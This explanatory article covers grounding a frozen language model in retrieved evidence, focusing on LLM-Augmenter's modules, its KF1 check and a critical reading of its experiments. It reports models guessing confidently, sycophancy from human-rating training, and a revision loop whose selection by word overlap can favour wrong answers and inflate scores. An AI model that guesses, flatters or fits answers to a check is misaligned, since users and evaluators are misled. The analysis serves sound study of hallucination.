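# Grounding a fixed language model in retrieved evidence and automated feedback to reduce hallucination

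## What it means to ground a fixed language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives text, called a prompt, from a user or another program and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. The parameters store whatever the model can reproduce about the world, but not as a list of facts that anyone could look up or correct.

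Grounding a language model means having it base its answers on text from outside the model. A surrounding program searches a document collection or the web, adds the results to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. Some systems also check the answer against the retrieved text and, if the check fails, ask the model to try again with feedback. Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023) described one such system, LLM-Augmenter, in *Check Your Facts and Try Again*. They built it around ChatGPT at Microsoft Research without changing the model itself.

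Grounding aims to reduce hallucination, a word that researchers use for two different faults. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as fluent, confident output that is factually incorrect. Others use the word for output that the available evidence does not support, whether or not it is true. An experiment can show progress on one fault and none on the other, so it matters which one the experimenters measured.

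### Why models state falsehoods fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. All three answers had the right form, and nothing in them would warn a reader that they were wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, and try to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. A sorter that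 often takes errors for valid statements belongs to a model that gives those errors real probability, and such a model will sometimes write them. This leads to a lower bound on the share of the model's output that is wrong:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the sorter's error rate, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. The model is prone to errors on birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes $|V|/|E|$ tiny, and because birthdays follow no pattern that would let a sorter infer a date missing from the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model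 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, since the share of facts seen once estimates the share never seen.

The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors, but it does not make falsehoods unavoidable for every system. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be a poor model of the text.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model for such tests teach it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies training on human ratings as another source of hallucination,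 because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

The newest models still guess, though at very different rates. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 factual questions and allows no tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model gets no documents and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

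| Model | Developer | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The calculation leaves out everything the model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together, the rate and the net score imply that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and about 17% incorrectly.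 Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, and its share of incorrect answers comes to about 5%.

A model with higher accuracy does not necessarily have a lower guessing rate. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but three other models have the lowest guessing rates.

All these figures measure how models answer from memory, not how they do with good evidence in the prompt. They are still relevant to whether the model should decide when to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that wrongly estimates whether it can answer a question may not use a search tool when it needs one. If a surrounding program always searches, the model doesn't have to make that decision.

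### Working from outside the model

A fixed language model is one used without changing its parameters. Researchers also call it frozen, or a black box when they can see only its text output. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on correcting a model when it answers and sorts the methods by where they act. Someone with the model's files can alter the scores it gives to candidate tokens or edit its internal activations without retraining it. Someone with only a text interface can change the prompt, revise the finished answer, or decline to answer. LLM-Augmenter relies on the prompt and the finished answer. Only the language model is fixed, so engineers may still train the search component or the checker around it.

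People often work with a fixed model because they have no choice. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the parameters private, so its customers can only send and receive text. Cost is another reason. Peng and colleagues noted that almost all earlier methods for adding outside knowledge required further training of the model, which they expected to become prohibitively expensive as models grew. They also described a language model's memory as lossy, because the model retains what it was trained on imperfectly and can distort it when generalising.

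Their other two reasons would apply even if training were cheap and every model were open. Facts change after training ends, so what a model learned about subjects like the news becomes outdated. Much useful information is also private, and a firm may want answers drawn from its customer records without adding those records to the training data of a model that other people use. Keeping the facts in a separate collection addresses both problems, since the firm can update the collection overnight and control who searches it. A reader can also inspect the passage behind an answer, which isn't possible when the answer comes from the model's parameters.

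### Grounded versus factually correct

An answer is grounded if the supplied evidence supports it, and factually correct if it is true. Huang illustrates the difference with a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it now.

Suppose a town's web page from 2023 lists Ruiz as mayor, but Chen has since taken over. A program retrieves the page and asks a model who the mayor is. The answer "Ruiz" would be grounded in the page but false, while "Chen" would be true but unsupported by it. The model must have drawn "Chen" from memory or guessed. If the program had retrieved this year's page instead, "Chen" would be both grounded and true. The right answer also depends on the question. If the model is asked who the mayor was according to the 2023 page, it should answer "Ruiz".

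"Hallucination" can therefore mean a false answer, here "Ruiz", or an answer the evidence doesn't support, here "Chen". A program that compares answers only with retrieved text uses the second meaning, and how closely its results also match the truth depends on the quality and date of that text.

### From trained retrieval to the revision loop

Retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for fetching text before answering, dates from 2020, and its first version trained the language model instead of keeping it fixed. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A query encoder turned the question into a vector too, and the system fetched the passages whose vectors matched it best. BART, a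 language model with 400 million parameters, then wrote the answer from the question and those passages. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and BART together on pairs of questions and answers, but left the passage vectors unchanged. They also showed that replacing the collection of passages updated the system's knowledge. The experiments in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a much simpler method, in which an off-the-shelf search system fetched text from Wikipedia and the text was added to the prompt with the question. This significantly improved the smaller models. It also needs no access to a model's parameters, so in 2023 Peng and colleagues could apply the same idea to ChatGPT, which they treated as a black box.

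The 2020 results already showed that a system can answer correctly without support from the passages it retrieves. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy a span of text, and it does improve accuracy. But it also means that the model still answers from memory when the retrieved passages lack the answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants every answer to rest on a source.

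Checking the answer is an attempt to catch such cases. With a check added, the procedure becomes a revision loop:

1. A retriever, the component that searches a collection or the web, turns the question into a query and returns passages.
2. The program links, filters and orders the passages and puts the result in the prompt as evidence. This is evidence consolidation.
3. The fixed model reads the prompt and writes a candidate answer, which the user does not yet see.
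4. A checker, either a simple rule or another model, scores the candidate answer, usually by comparing it with the evidence.
5. If the score is too low, the program adds feedback to the prompt, a message about what is wrong, and the model answers again. An answer that passes goes to the user.

Each step can fail, as the example of the imaginary town's mayor shows. Search fails if it returns only the 2023 page. Huang notes that when a question needs several searches, one mistaken name early on can steer every later search towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject. Selection fails if the search finds both pages but the filter keeps the old one, perhaps because its wording is closer to the question. Reading fails if this year's page is in the prompt but the model still answers "Ruiz", either from memory or because it did not use a passage deep inside a long prompt.

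A checker can misjudge whether a passage supports a claim. Even a flawless test of grounding can let a wrong answer through, as it will with "Ruiz" if it is given only the 2023 page. Accepting a wrong or unsupported answer is called a false acceptance. Having the fixed model check its own answer adds another weakness, because the check draws on the same memory as the answer.

A revised answer may repeat the original mistake, or it may match the evidence but no longer answer the user's question. It may also be worse than the first answer. Suppose the model first answers "Chen" from memory and the only evidence is the old page. The checker rejects the name as unsupported, the feedback reports a conflict with the evidence, and the second attempt is "Ruiz". The revision has replaced a true answer with a false one, even though the new answer is better grounded. More generally, Chen and colleagues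 note that retrieval makes unsupported claims less likely but gives no statistical guarantee that the final answer is correct.

A program can give the same wrong answer whether it searched badly, relied on the wrong page or failed to use the right one, so a score for final answers cannot identify the cause. Huang suggests three ways to tell these causes apart: giving the model a verified passage directly, replacing that passage with a plausible false one, or moving the verified passage to a different place in an otherwise identical prompt.

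## How LLM-Augmenter works, step by step

LLM-Augmenter divides the revision loop among separate modules. Peng and colleagues designed it in 2023, when heavy demand limited how often they could query ChatGPT. The program surrounding the model controls every search, whereas many newer models can call a search tool themselves.

The paper illustrates this with a football question: which player joined the Los Angeles Galaxy in 2013 from a team with 12 international titles? The Galaxy's transfer table for that season lists eight arrivals and their previous clubs, but not what those clubs had won. That information is in articles about the clubs, which may not mention the Galaxy. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it means going from one document to another.

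The right answer is Juninho, a midfielder who came from the Brazilian club São Paulo. São Paulo has won 12 international trophies: three Copa Libertadores, two Recopa Sudamericanas, two Intercontinental Cups and five other competitions once each. In the illustration, the model's first answer is Jaime Penedo, a goalkeeper from the Guatemalan club C.S.D. Municipal. Penedo did make that move in 2013, but the model's description of Municipal as a team with 12 international titles is unsupported. The model could have taken that phrase from the question.

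### The conversation as a series of decisions

Peng and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. It has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of possible states. A state is everything the program has on record at one moment, such as the user's question, the evidence and the answers so far.
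- $A$ is the set of actions the program can take, such as fetching evidence or querying the language model.
- $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The program can't be sure of the result in advance, since a search may return nothing useful and the model may answer the same prompt in different ways.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a number that comes from users or from a simulation of them.
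- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts for $\gamma^k$ times its face value, so a low $\gamma$ favours quick results.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. The state must therefore include any part of the past that still matters. For example, if the program has already rejected an answer, the state must include that rejection.

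Defining states, actions and rewards helps with training because a standard learning algorithm can then search for a good way of choosing actions. An engineer could build the revision loop without this notation. The experiments made little use of the full framework. Each test was close to a single exchange between user and system, so Peng and colleagues did not need to set $\gamma$.

### What Working Memory holds

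The program keeps the current state as six items in a module called Working Memory. The right-hand column shows what each item would contain in the football example just after the check on the first answer.

| Item | Meaning | Football example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | The user's current question | Which 2013 Galaxy signing came from a team with 12 international titles? |
| $e$ | Consolidated evidence for the question | The 2013 transfers, linked to information on the players' former clubs |
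| $o$ | The candidate answers so far | Jaime Penedo, from C.S.D. Municipal |
| $u$ | A score for each candidate answer | Too low to pass |
| $f$ | Feedback in words | No information about the number of international titles |
| $h_q$ | The conversation before the question | Empty |

ChatGPT has access to this record only through what the program copies into a prompt. A user normally sees only the final answer the program sends.

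### The Policy: what to do next

The Policy module chooses the next action. It can collect evidence, ask the language model for a candidate answer, or send the user an answer that has passed the check. In the football example, it would collect evidence, request an answer, and then request another after the answer "Penedo" fails the check.

The simplest Policy is a list of if-then rules. Peng and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that searches the product database whenever a customer names a product. For their ChatGPT experiments, they wrote a rule that collects evidence for every question. They also tried asking ChatGPT whether it needed outside knowledge, which reduces the number of searches but depends on ChatGPT answering correctly.

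A Policy can also be a neural network $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Given a state, the network assigns a probability to each action. Training looks for the parameters with the highest expected reward:

$$\underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S,\ a \sim \pi_\theta}[R(s,a)]$$

Peng and colleagues used T5-Base, a small pre-trained text model, as the network and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, to train it. REINFORCE lets the network try actions, records the reward for each, and shifts the parameters in proportion to

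$$R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Multiplying it by the reward makes the update larger for actions with higher rewards. The calculation uses only the reward's numerical value and the small network's gradient, with nothing from inside ChatGPT, so the method is suitable for a controller around a black-box model.

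Learning of this kind usually takes many conversations, which are expensive to collect with real people. Peng and colleagues therefore propose training the network in three stages. It first imitates hand-written rules, then trains with a language model that simulates users, and finally learns from real users. In the second stage, any answer that passes the system's own check can become a training example. This saves human labour, but an answer that the check wrongly accepts can also enter the training data as an example of success.

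### The Knowledge Consolidator: finding and linking evidence

When the Policy calls for evidence, a module called the Knowledge Consolidator collects it in three stages.

A retriever first generates search queries from the question and the earlier conversation. It needs the conversation because a question like "Is their beer a good value for the money?" makes a poor query without the restaurant's name. The retriever then sends the queries to outside services. In the general design, these include Bing, for web pages such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit messages, and specialised databases of material like restaurant reviews and product specifications.

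Next, an entity linker connects each person, club or other named thing in the results to its description on Wikipedia. The output is a graph, with pieces of text as points and the links between them as lines. For the football question, a search that matches the words "2013", "Los Angeles Galaxy" and "transferred" could find the transfer table, but would be much less likely to find an account of São Paulo's trophies. The linker can reach such an account through the club's name in Juninho's row of the table.

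The graph now contains material on every club in the table, most of it useless for this question. An evidence chainer removes the irrelevant material and keeps a shortlist of chains, which are sequences of linked pieces of evidence. Peng and colleagues show two chains for the football question, one on the players who transferred in 2013 and one on their former clubs. With both in the prompt, the language model can compare the clubs' records without relying on memorized facts.

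The chainer selects relevant evidence, but no stage tests whether a source is true. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that outside sources could make answers less factual, and recommend encouraging users to check them.

The experiments used a simpler version of this module for some tasks. For chat about the news and for customer service, Peng and colleagues used only BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for passage length. For a customer-service query, BM25 returned five snippets from reviews and lists of frequently asked questions. For questions about Wikipedia, they used DPR, which compares vectors in the same way as the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues. They then added the linker and chainer from CORE, an earlier system for answering questions from both tables and text. The football example used this fuller version.

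### The Prompt Engine: what the model reads

The Prompt Engine combines a task instruction, the question and any earlier conversation into one text prompt. It adds evidence if the Knowledge Consolidator has supplied some, and feedback if the check has rejected an answer.

For Wikipedia questions, the instruction is written in the first person and describes the model as "a highly intelligent question answering bot" that can use documents and tables. The model is to answer any question "rooted in truth" and reply with the single word "Unknown" to nonsense, trickery or a question with no clear answer. The instruction is followed by the label "Working Memory" with the evidence, then the question, and finally the label "Answer", from which ChatGPT continues the text. In the football example, the model would read the transfer information and the clubs' records before the question.

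For customer service, Peng and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to act as a travel-planning chatbot and to answer "nicely and accurately based on the knowledge snippets". When they tested ChatGPT on its own, they removed the snippets and told it only to answer nicely, so the two prompts differ in their instructions as well as their evidence.

The system adds the feedback to the prompt for the next attempt, but the printed templates cover the first attempt and don't show where feedback goes. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to decide where to put the feedback and whether to include the rejected answer with it.

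### The Utility module: a score and a message

The Utility module checks each candidate answer and returns a score $u$ and a feedback message $f$.

The score can come from a trained model or a rule. The model might learn from human preferences to rate fluency, informativeness or factuality. A rule might test whether a reply in a restaurant-booking service keeps to the booking. Different tasks need different tests, and a system could combine scores from several, but Peng and colleagues used one test at a time.

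For feedback, the design proposes a separate text-generating model, written as

$$f = Q_\psi(q, e, o, h_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the model and $\psi$ its parameters. The model takes the question, the evidence, the candidate answer and the earlier conversation as inputs, so it can compare the answer with the evidence and identify what is wrong. In the football example, the feedback is that Penedo did come from Municipal, but "there is no information about the number of international titles". ChatGPT can then look for a different club whose 12 titles do appear in the evidence.

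The experiments did not use a trained feedback model of this kind. As standard feedback, Peng and colleagues sent the same message whenever the score fell below a threshold: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." If ChatGPT had given the Penedo answer, this message would not have specified whether the player, the transfer or the title count was wrong. They also tested a version in which ChatGPT criticised its own answers and suggested improvements, which produced more detailed feedback.

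### Knowledge F1

In the two dialogue tasks the score was Knowledge F1, or KF1, a measure from earlier research on conversation systems. It counts the words that an answer shares with the evidence. Let $|A|$ be the number of words in the answer, $|E|$ the number in the evidence, and $|A \cap E|$ the number they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the proportion of the answer's words that match the evidence, and recall is the proportion of the evidence's words that match the answer:

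$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}$$

KF1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

$$\text{KF1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap E|}{|A| + |E|}$$

Suppose the evidence is "The museum opened in 1986", and compare two answers.

| Answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | KF1 |
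|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1987 | the, museum, opened, in | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| It began welcoming visitors in 1986 | in, 1986 | 2/6 | 2/5 | 0.36 |

The false answer scores more than twice as high as the true one because it copies the sentence and changes only the year, while the true answer is a paraphrase that rewords nearly everything else. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the false answer and reject the true one, and lowering it to 0.3 would accept both. Some programs drop words like "the" before counting, but the false answer still scores higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.40.

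Word overlap would not reliably catch the football mistake either. Suppose the evidence is shortened to: "Juninho transferred in from São Paulo. Jaime Penedo transferred in from C.S.D. Municipal. São Paulo has 12 international titles." The wrong answer, "Jaime Penedo transferred in from C.S.D. Municipal, a team with 12 international titles", gets a KF1 score of 0.63. The correct answer, with Juninho and São Paulo in place of Penedo and Municipal, gets 0.58. Both answers take nearly all their words from the evidence, and the wrong one scores slightly higher because Penedo's name and his club's name are longer. KF1 does not measure which words belong together, so it does not penalise an answer for giving one club's titles to another.

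For Wikipedia questions, Peng and colleagues used recall alone as the score. This removes the penalty for extra words, but the wrong answer still scores higher, 0.53 to 0.47. Scoring by recall also conflicts with the prompt's instruction that ChatGPT reply "Unknown" when a question has no clear answer. That reply has a recall of zero unless the evidence contains the word "unknown", so a recall threshold would reject it even when it was correct.

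### A rejected answer from the customer-service test

Peng and colleagues also published a case in which the KF1 check rejected a real answer from ChatGPT. A user planning a trip asked whether the beer at a suggested restaurant, The Nirala, was good value. The evidence was a handful of snippets, none of which mentioned beer. One review called the drinks well priced, another mentioned affordable prices on the drinks menu, and a third disliked the drink prices. A fourth said "I found them to be overpriced and mediocre" without making clear what "them" meant.

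Given this evidence, ChatGPT first apologized and said it had information only on the restaurant's location and price range, not on the value of the beer. The reply's KF1 score was below the threshold, so the program sent ChatGPT the standard message about inconsistency with the knowledge. ChatGPT then replied that some reviews described the drinks as well priced while others called the prices "overpriced and mediocre". This reply passed, and the program sent it to the user. The human reply in the dataset also described the reviews as split.

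If we apply the formula to the printed text, leaving out the labels that mark each snippet as a review, a question or an answer, the first reply scores about 0.20 and the second about 0.37. Most of the first reply's matches are common words such as "I" and "the". The second takes whole phrases from the reviews, and 18 of its 25 words match. The second reply is also more useful, so in this case the overlap score ranks the two correctly.

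The reason for the rejection is less convincing. The first reply correctly said that the snippets didn't describe the beer, although it was wrong to say that the model had information only on location and price range. A reply that admits ignorance usually shares few words with the evidence, so a KF1 check tends to reject it whether or not the evidence contains an answer. The feedback then prompts the model to use the snippets, which helped here because the reviews of the drinks were relevant. If the snippets were irrelevant, the same feedback could lead the model to replace "I don't know" with an unsupported answer that reuses their wording.

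The scores also depend on length. The snippets total 72 words, so a 25-word reply could score at most 0.52, even if every word came from them. A short, correct reply about one review would score much lower, and adding more of the snippets' wording would raise its score without making it more accurate. A threshold that suits a single sentence of evidence may therefore be far too strict for five long snippets.

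### The loop and its stopping rule

With the rule-based Policy and the template feedback, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
evidence = consolidate(search(question, history))
feedback = none

repeat:
    prompt = instruction + evidence + history + question + feedback
    answer = language_model(prompt)
    score  = utility(answer, evidence)

    if score >= threshold:
        send answer to user
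        stop

    feedback = "The response is inconsistent with the
                knowledge. Please generate again."
```

The loop stops when an answer passes. This version collects evidence only once, so after a failed check the model writes another answer from the same evidence. If the search had missed the article on São Paulo, rewriting the answer would not add the article to the prompt. The general design allows the Policy to call the Knowledge Consolidator again after a failure, which would be the better choice when the evidence caused the failure. But a low score alone doesn't show whether the evidence or the answer is the problem.

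The written rule also doesn't guarantee that the loop will end. If no answer reaches the threshold, the program keeps asking the model for another. A working system needs a maximum number of attempts and a fallback, such as sending the best-scoring candidate even though it failed the check, or telling the user that it found no supported answer. Peng and colleagues specify neither a maximum nor the value of the threshold. They announced a public release of their code, but SourcePulse's *LLM-Augmenter*, a third-party summary of the project's GitHub page, lists the implementation as still to come.

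Every extra attempt also makes the user wait longer. Peng and colleagues report that the system often queried ChatGPT twice for one response, and they consider this delay a main limitation. They suggest showing the user the first answer as ChatGPT writes it, then offering a revised one if the check finds a problem. An impatient user could stop at the first answer, but users would then sometimes read, and perhaps act on, an answer that the system was about to reject.

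### Which parts involve training

The language model stays fixed, but the design allows the Policy, the Knowledge Consolidator and the Utility module to be trained. The version that Peng and colleagues tested with ChatGPT relied much more on rules.

| Part | Options in the design | Used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Any model with a text interface | ChatGPT, with no change to its parameters |
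| Policy | Hand-written rules or a trained network | Hand-written rules with ChatGPT; trained T5-Base in a separate test |
| Retriever | Web search and database queries | BM25 for dialogue; DPR, a trained model, for Wikipedia questions |
| Linker and chainer | Modules that engineers can train | Components from CORE, for Wikipedia questions |
| Score | Trained models or rules | KF1 for dialogue; recall for Wikipedia questions |
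| Feedback | A trained text generator, a general language model or a template | A template; ChatGPT's own criticism in one comparison |

BM25, KF1 and the template involve no learning, but DPR uses trained networks to turn questions and passages into vectors. Using the system in a new field could therefore require training a retriever on that field's documents, even though the language model stays fixed.

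Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to train the T5-Base Policy, on the customer-service task. They had no rewards from real users, so they used KF1 as the reward. The Policy therefore learned to choose actions that increased word overlap with the evidence. If the two museum answers had come up during training, the one with the wrong year would have received the higher reward.

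## What the LLM-Augmenter experiments measured

Peng and colleagues tested LLM-Augmenter on news conversation, customer service and questions about Wikipedia, using the early 2023 version of ChatGPT as the fixed model. For each task, they ran ChatGPT alone, then with retrieved evidence, then with both evidence and feedback. Comparing each run with the next separates the effect of retrieving evidence from the effect of revising answers in response to feedback.

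### The three tasks

For News Chat, Peng and colleagues followed the design of DSTC7 Track 2, an earlier research competition. They gathered Reddit threads from 2021 and 2022 that linked to articles on a chosen list of news sites, and the system had to write the next reply. They used ROUGE, a word-overlap score, to pick the article passage that best matched each conversation, and treated that passage as the correct evidence. Dropping threads with low overlap left 1,370 examples. Because they chose the passages automatically, some may not be the evidence a good reply needed. The filter also favoured conversations on which a system can score well by word overlap.

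Customer Service, the source of the question about The Nirala's beer, comes from another competition, DSTC11 Track 5. *What do others think?* (2023) describes the underlying dataset, which has 19,696 requests that call for other customers' opinions. A reply draws on about four snippets on average. The competition's test set was not yet available, so Peng and colleagues used the validation set. They did not train ChatGPT on the data, but they don't say how they set the check's threshold. If they tuned it on the validation set, the scores are somewhat too high.

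Peng and colleagues use the name Wiki QA for OTT-QA, a set of about 40,000 questions with short answers. The evidence is spread over 400,000 tables and 6 million passages from Wikipedia. A single piece of evidence is enough for 13% of the questions, while 57% need two steps and 30% need more. Peng and colleagues do not specify which part of the dataset they used. The development and test parts have about 2,000 questions each, according to *HELIOS* (2026).

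### What evidence and feedback each added

The main score in both dialogue tasks was KF1, the word-overlap measure also used as the check. The table shows it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Run | News Chat | Customer Service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 26.71 | 31.33 |
| Retrieved evidence | 34.96 | 34.07 |
| Retrieved evidence and feedback | 36.41 | 37.41 |
| Correct passage supplied | 57.44 | 45.63 |
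| Correct passage and feedback | 60.76 | 52.83 |

In News Chat, retrieved evidence raised KF1 by 8.25 points and feedback added another 1.45. In Customer Service, evidence added 2.74 points, less than half of the total gain, and feedback added 3.34. Peng and colleagues write that retrieved evidence improved KF1 by about 10 points in News Chat and 6 in Customer Service, but their tables show gains of that size only for evidence and feedback together (9.70 and 6.08).

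In the last two rows, ChatGPT received the correct passage instead of search results. Even without feedback, this raised KF1 by 22 points over retrieved evidence in News Chat and by nearly 12 in Customer Service. Adding feedback to retrieved evidence raised KF1 far less, which suggests that better search would have helped more than better revision.

The size of that difference is partly an artefact of the measure. KF1 measures an answer's overlap with the correct passage, so ChatGPT could raise its score just by copying from its prompt. But copying probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because BLEURT, which compares an answer with a human reply, also rose in Customer Service, from 47.21 with retrieved evidence to 54.38 with the correct passage.

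### Longer replies in Customer Service

Peng and colleagues also used several standard measures to score how similar the replies were to the human reply in the dataset. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of text. The table gives the Customer Service results when the system was not given the correct passage.

| Measure | ChatGPT alone | Evidence | Evidence and feedback |
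|---|---|---|---|
| KF1 | 31.33 | 34.07 | 37.41 |
| BLEU | 4.70 | 4.78 | 3.86 |
| ROUGE | 24.02 | 24.52 | 24.20 |
| METEOR | 12.83 | 13.61 | 14.74 |
| BERTScore | 87.88 | 87.96 | 87.58 |
| BARTScore | 1.53 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| BLEURT | 47.99 | 47.21 | 44.71 |
| Average length in words | 28.81 | 32.65 | 45.07 |

Feedback raised KF1 but lowered BLEU by about a fifth, and BLEURT fell below its level for ChatGPT alone. METEOR and BARTScore rose. METEOR gives more weight to recall than to precision, so it penalizes long answers less. Replies grew by 38%, to 45 words, while human replies in this dataset average about 24. Feedback had the same side effects when the correct passage was supplied. BLEU fell from 6.54 to 5.63, BLEURT fell from 54.38 to 52.49, and replies lengthened from 33 to 45 words.

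The longer replies were less like what a human agent wrote, but not necessarily less true or worse for a customer. Their length makes the KF1 gain harder to interpret, because KF1 can rise with length alone. If the evidence is 72 words long, as in the restaurant example, and half of a reply's words match it, a 33-word reply scores 31 and a 45-word reply scores 38. The extra length could account for the whole 3.34-point gain from feedback, even if the model used the evidence no more faithfully than before.

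The results for feedback were better on News Chat. BLEU rose from 6.71 to 7.63 and BLEURT from 26.89 to 27.71, although replies also lengthened there, from 47 to 54 words.

### Steering and grading with the same score

The system used KF1 to decide which answers to send, and Peng and colleagues then graded those answers with KF1, which almost guarantees a higher score. Suppose a model's replies are equally likely to score 30 or 40, and feedback has no effect on them. A program that rejects every 30 and asks again will send only 40s. The average rises from 35 to 40, although the model writes no better than before. Users would still benefit from getting only the better replies if KF1 measured grounding almost perfectly. But KF1 can score a wrong answer above a right one, as the museum example showed, so selecting by KF1 also favors answers that it scores too high.

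In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly in machine translation. They had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each English text into Chinese and used an automatic score to choose among them. When they chose with COMET, a trained quality score, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. Compared with human ratings, COMET also overrated the output of a system that had used COMET to choose its translations. Grading with a different score does not necessarily solve the problem, because scores closely related to the one used for choosing were inflated too.

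In LLM-Augmenter, the check that guided revisions and the final grade compared the answer with the same text only when Peng and colleagues supplied the correct passage. In the runs with retrieved evidence, the check used the retrieved snippets, while the grade used the correct passage. Feedback raised KF1 more than twice as much when the two texts were the same, by 3.32 points rather than 1.45 in News Chat and by 7.20 rather than 3.34 in Customer Service. Better evidence may have led to better revisions, but one would also expect this pattern if the loop were fitting answers to the score.

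### Wiki QA

Wiki QA is a better test of feedback because the final grade does not depend on the evidence. Peng and colleagues compared each answer word by word with the dataset's annotated answer. They calculated precision, recall and F1 as they did for KF1, but with the annotated answer in place of the evidence.

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.59 |
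| Plain retrieval (DPR) | 2.08 | 4.31 | 2.38 |
| Consolidated evidence (CORE) | 7.06 | 14.77 | 8.08 |
| Consolidated evidence and feedback | 8.93 | 33.87 | 11.80 |

ChatGPT alone declined to answer 17% of the questions, and Peng and colleagues found that most of its errors were invented answers. Plain retrieval helped only a little. Linking tables to related passages and chaining them more than tripled F1, the largest gain in the results table. Each run used the top five pieces of evidence, so the gain came from choosing and connecting evidence rather than using more of it.

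Feedback then raised F1 by 3.72 points and more than doubled recall. The check for this task gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the evidence, and long answers can have high recall without being useful. The consolidated evidence contained the right answer for 50.83% of the questions, so a program that pasted all the evidence into its reply would reach a recall of at least 50.83. But such a reply would have very low precision, whereas feedback raised precision from 7.06 to 8.93. Feedback probably got ChatGPT to include more right answers, though some of the extra recall may have come from longer replies.

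F1 measures word overlap with the annotated answer, so a score of 11.80 doesn't mean that about 12% of the answers were right. If the annotated answer is "Juninho" and the system replies, "The player who joined from São Paulo, a team with 12 international titles, was Juninho," the reply is correct but its F1 is only 12.5, because just one of its 15 words matches. ChatGPT tended to answer in sentences, which kept its scores low, and Peng and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap between its scores and those of the best trained system.

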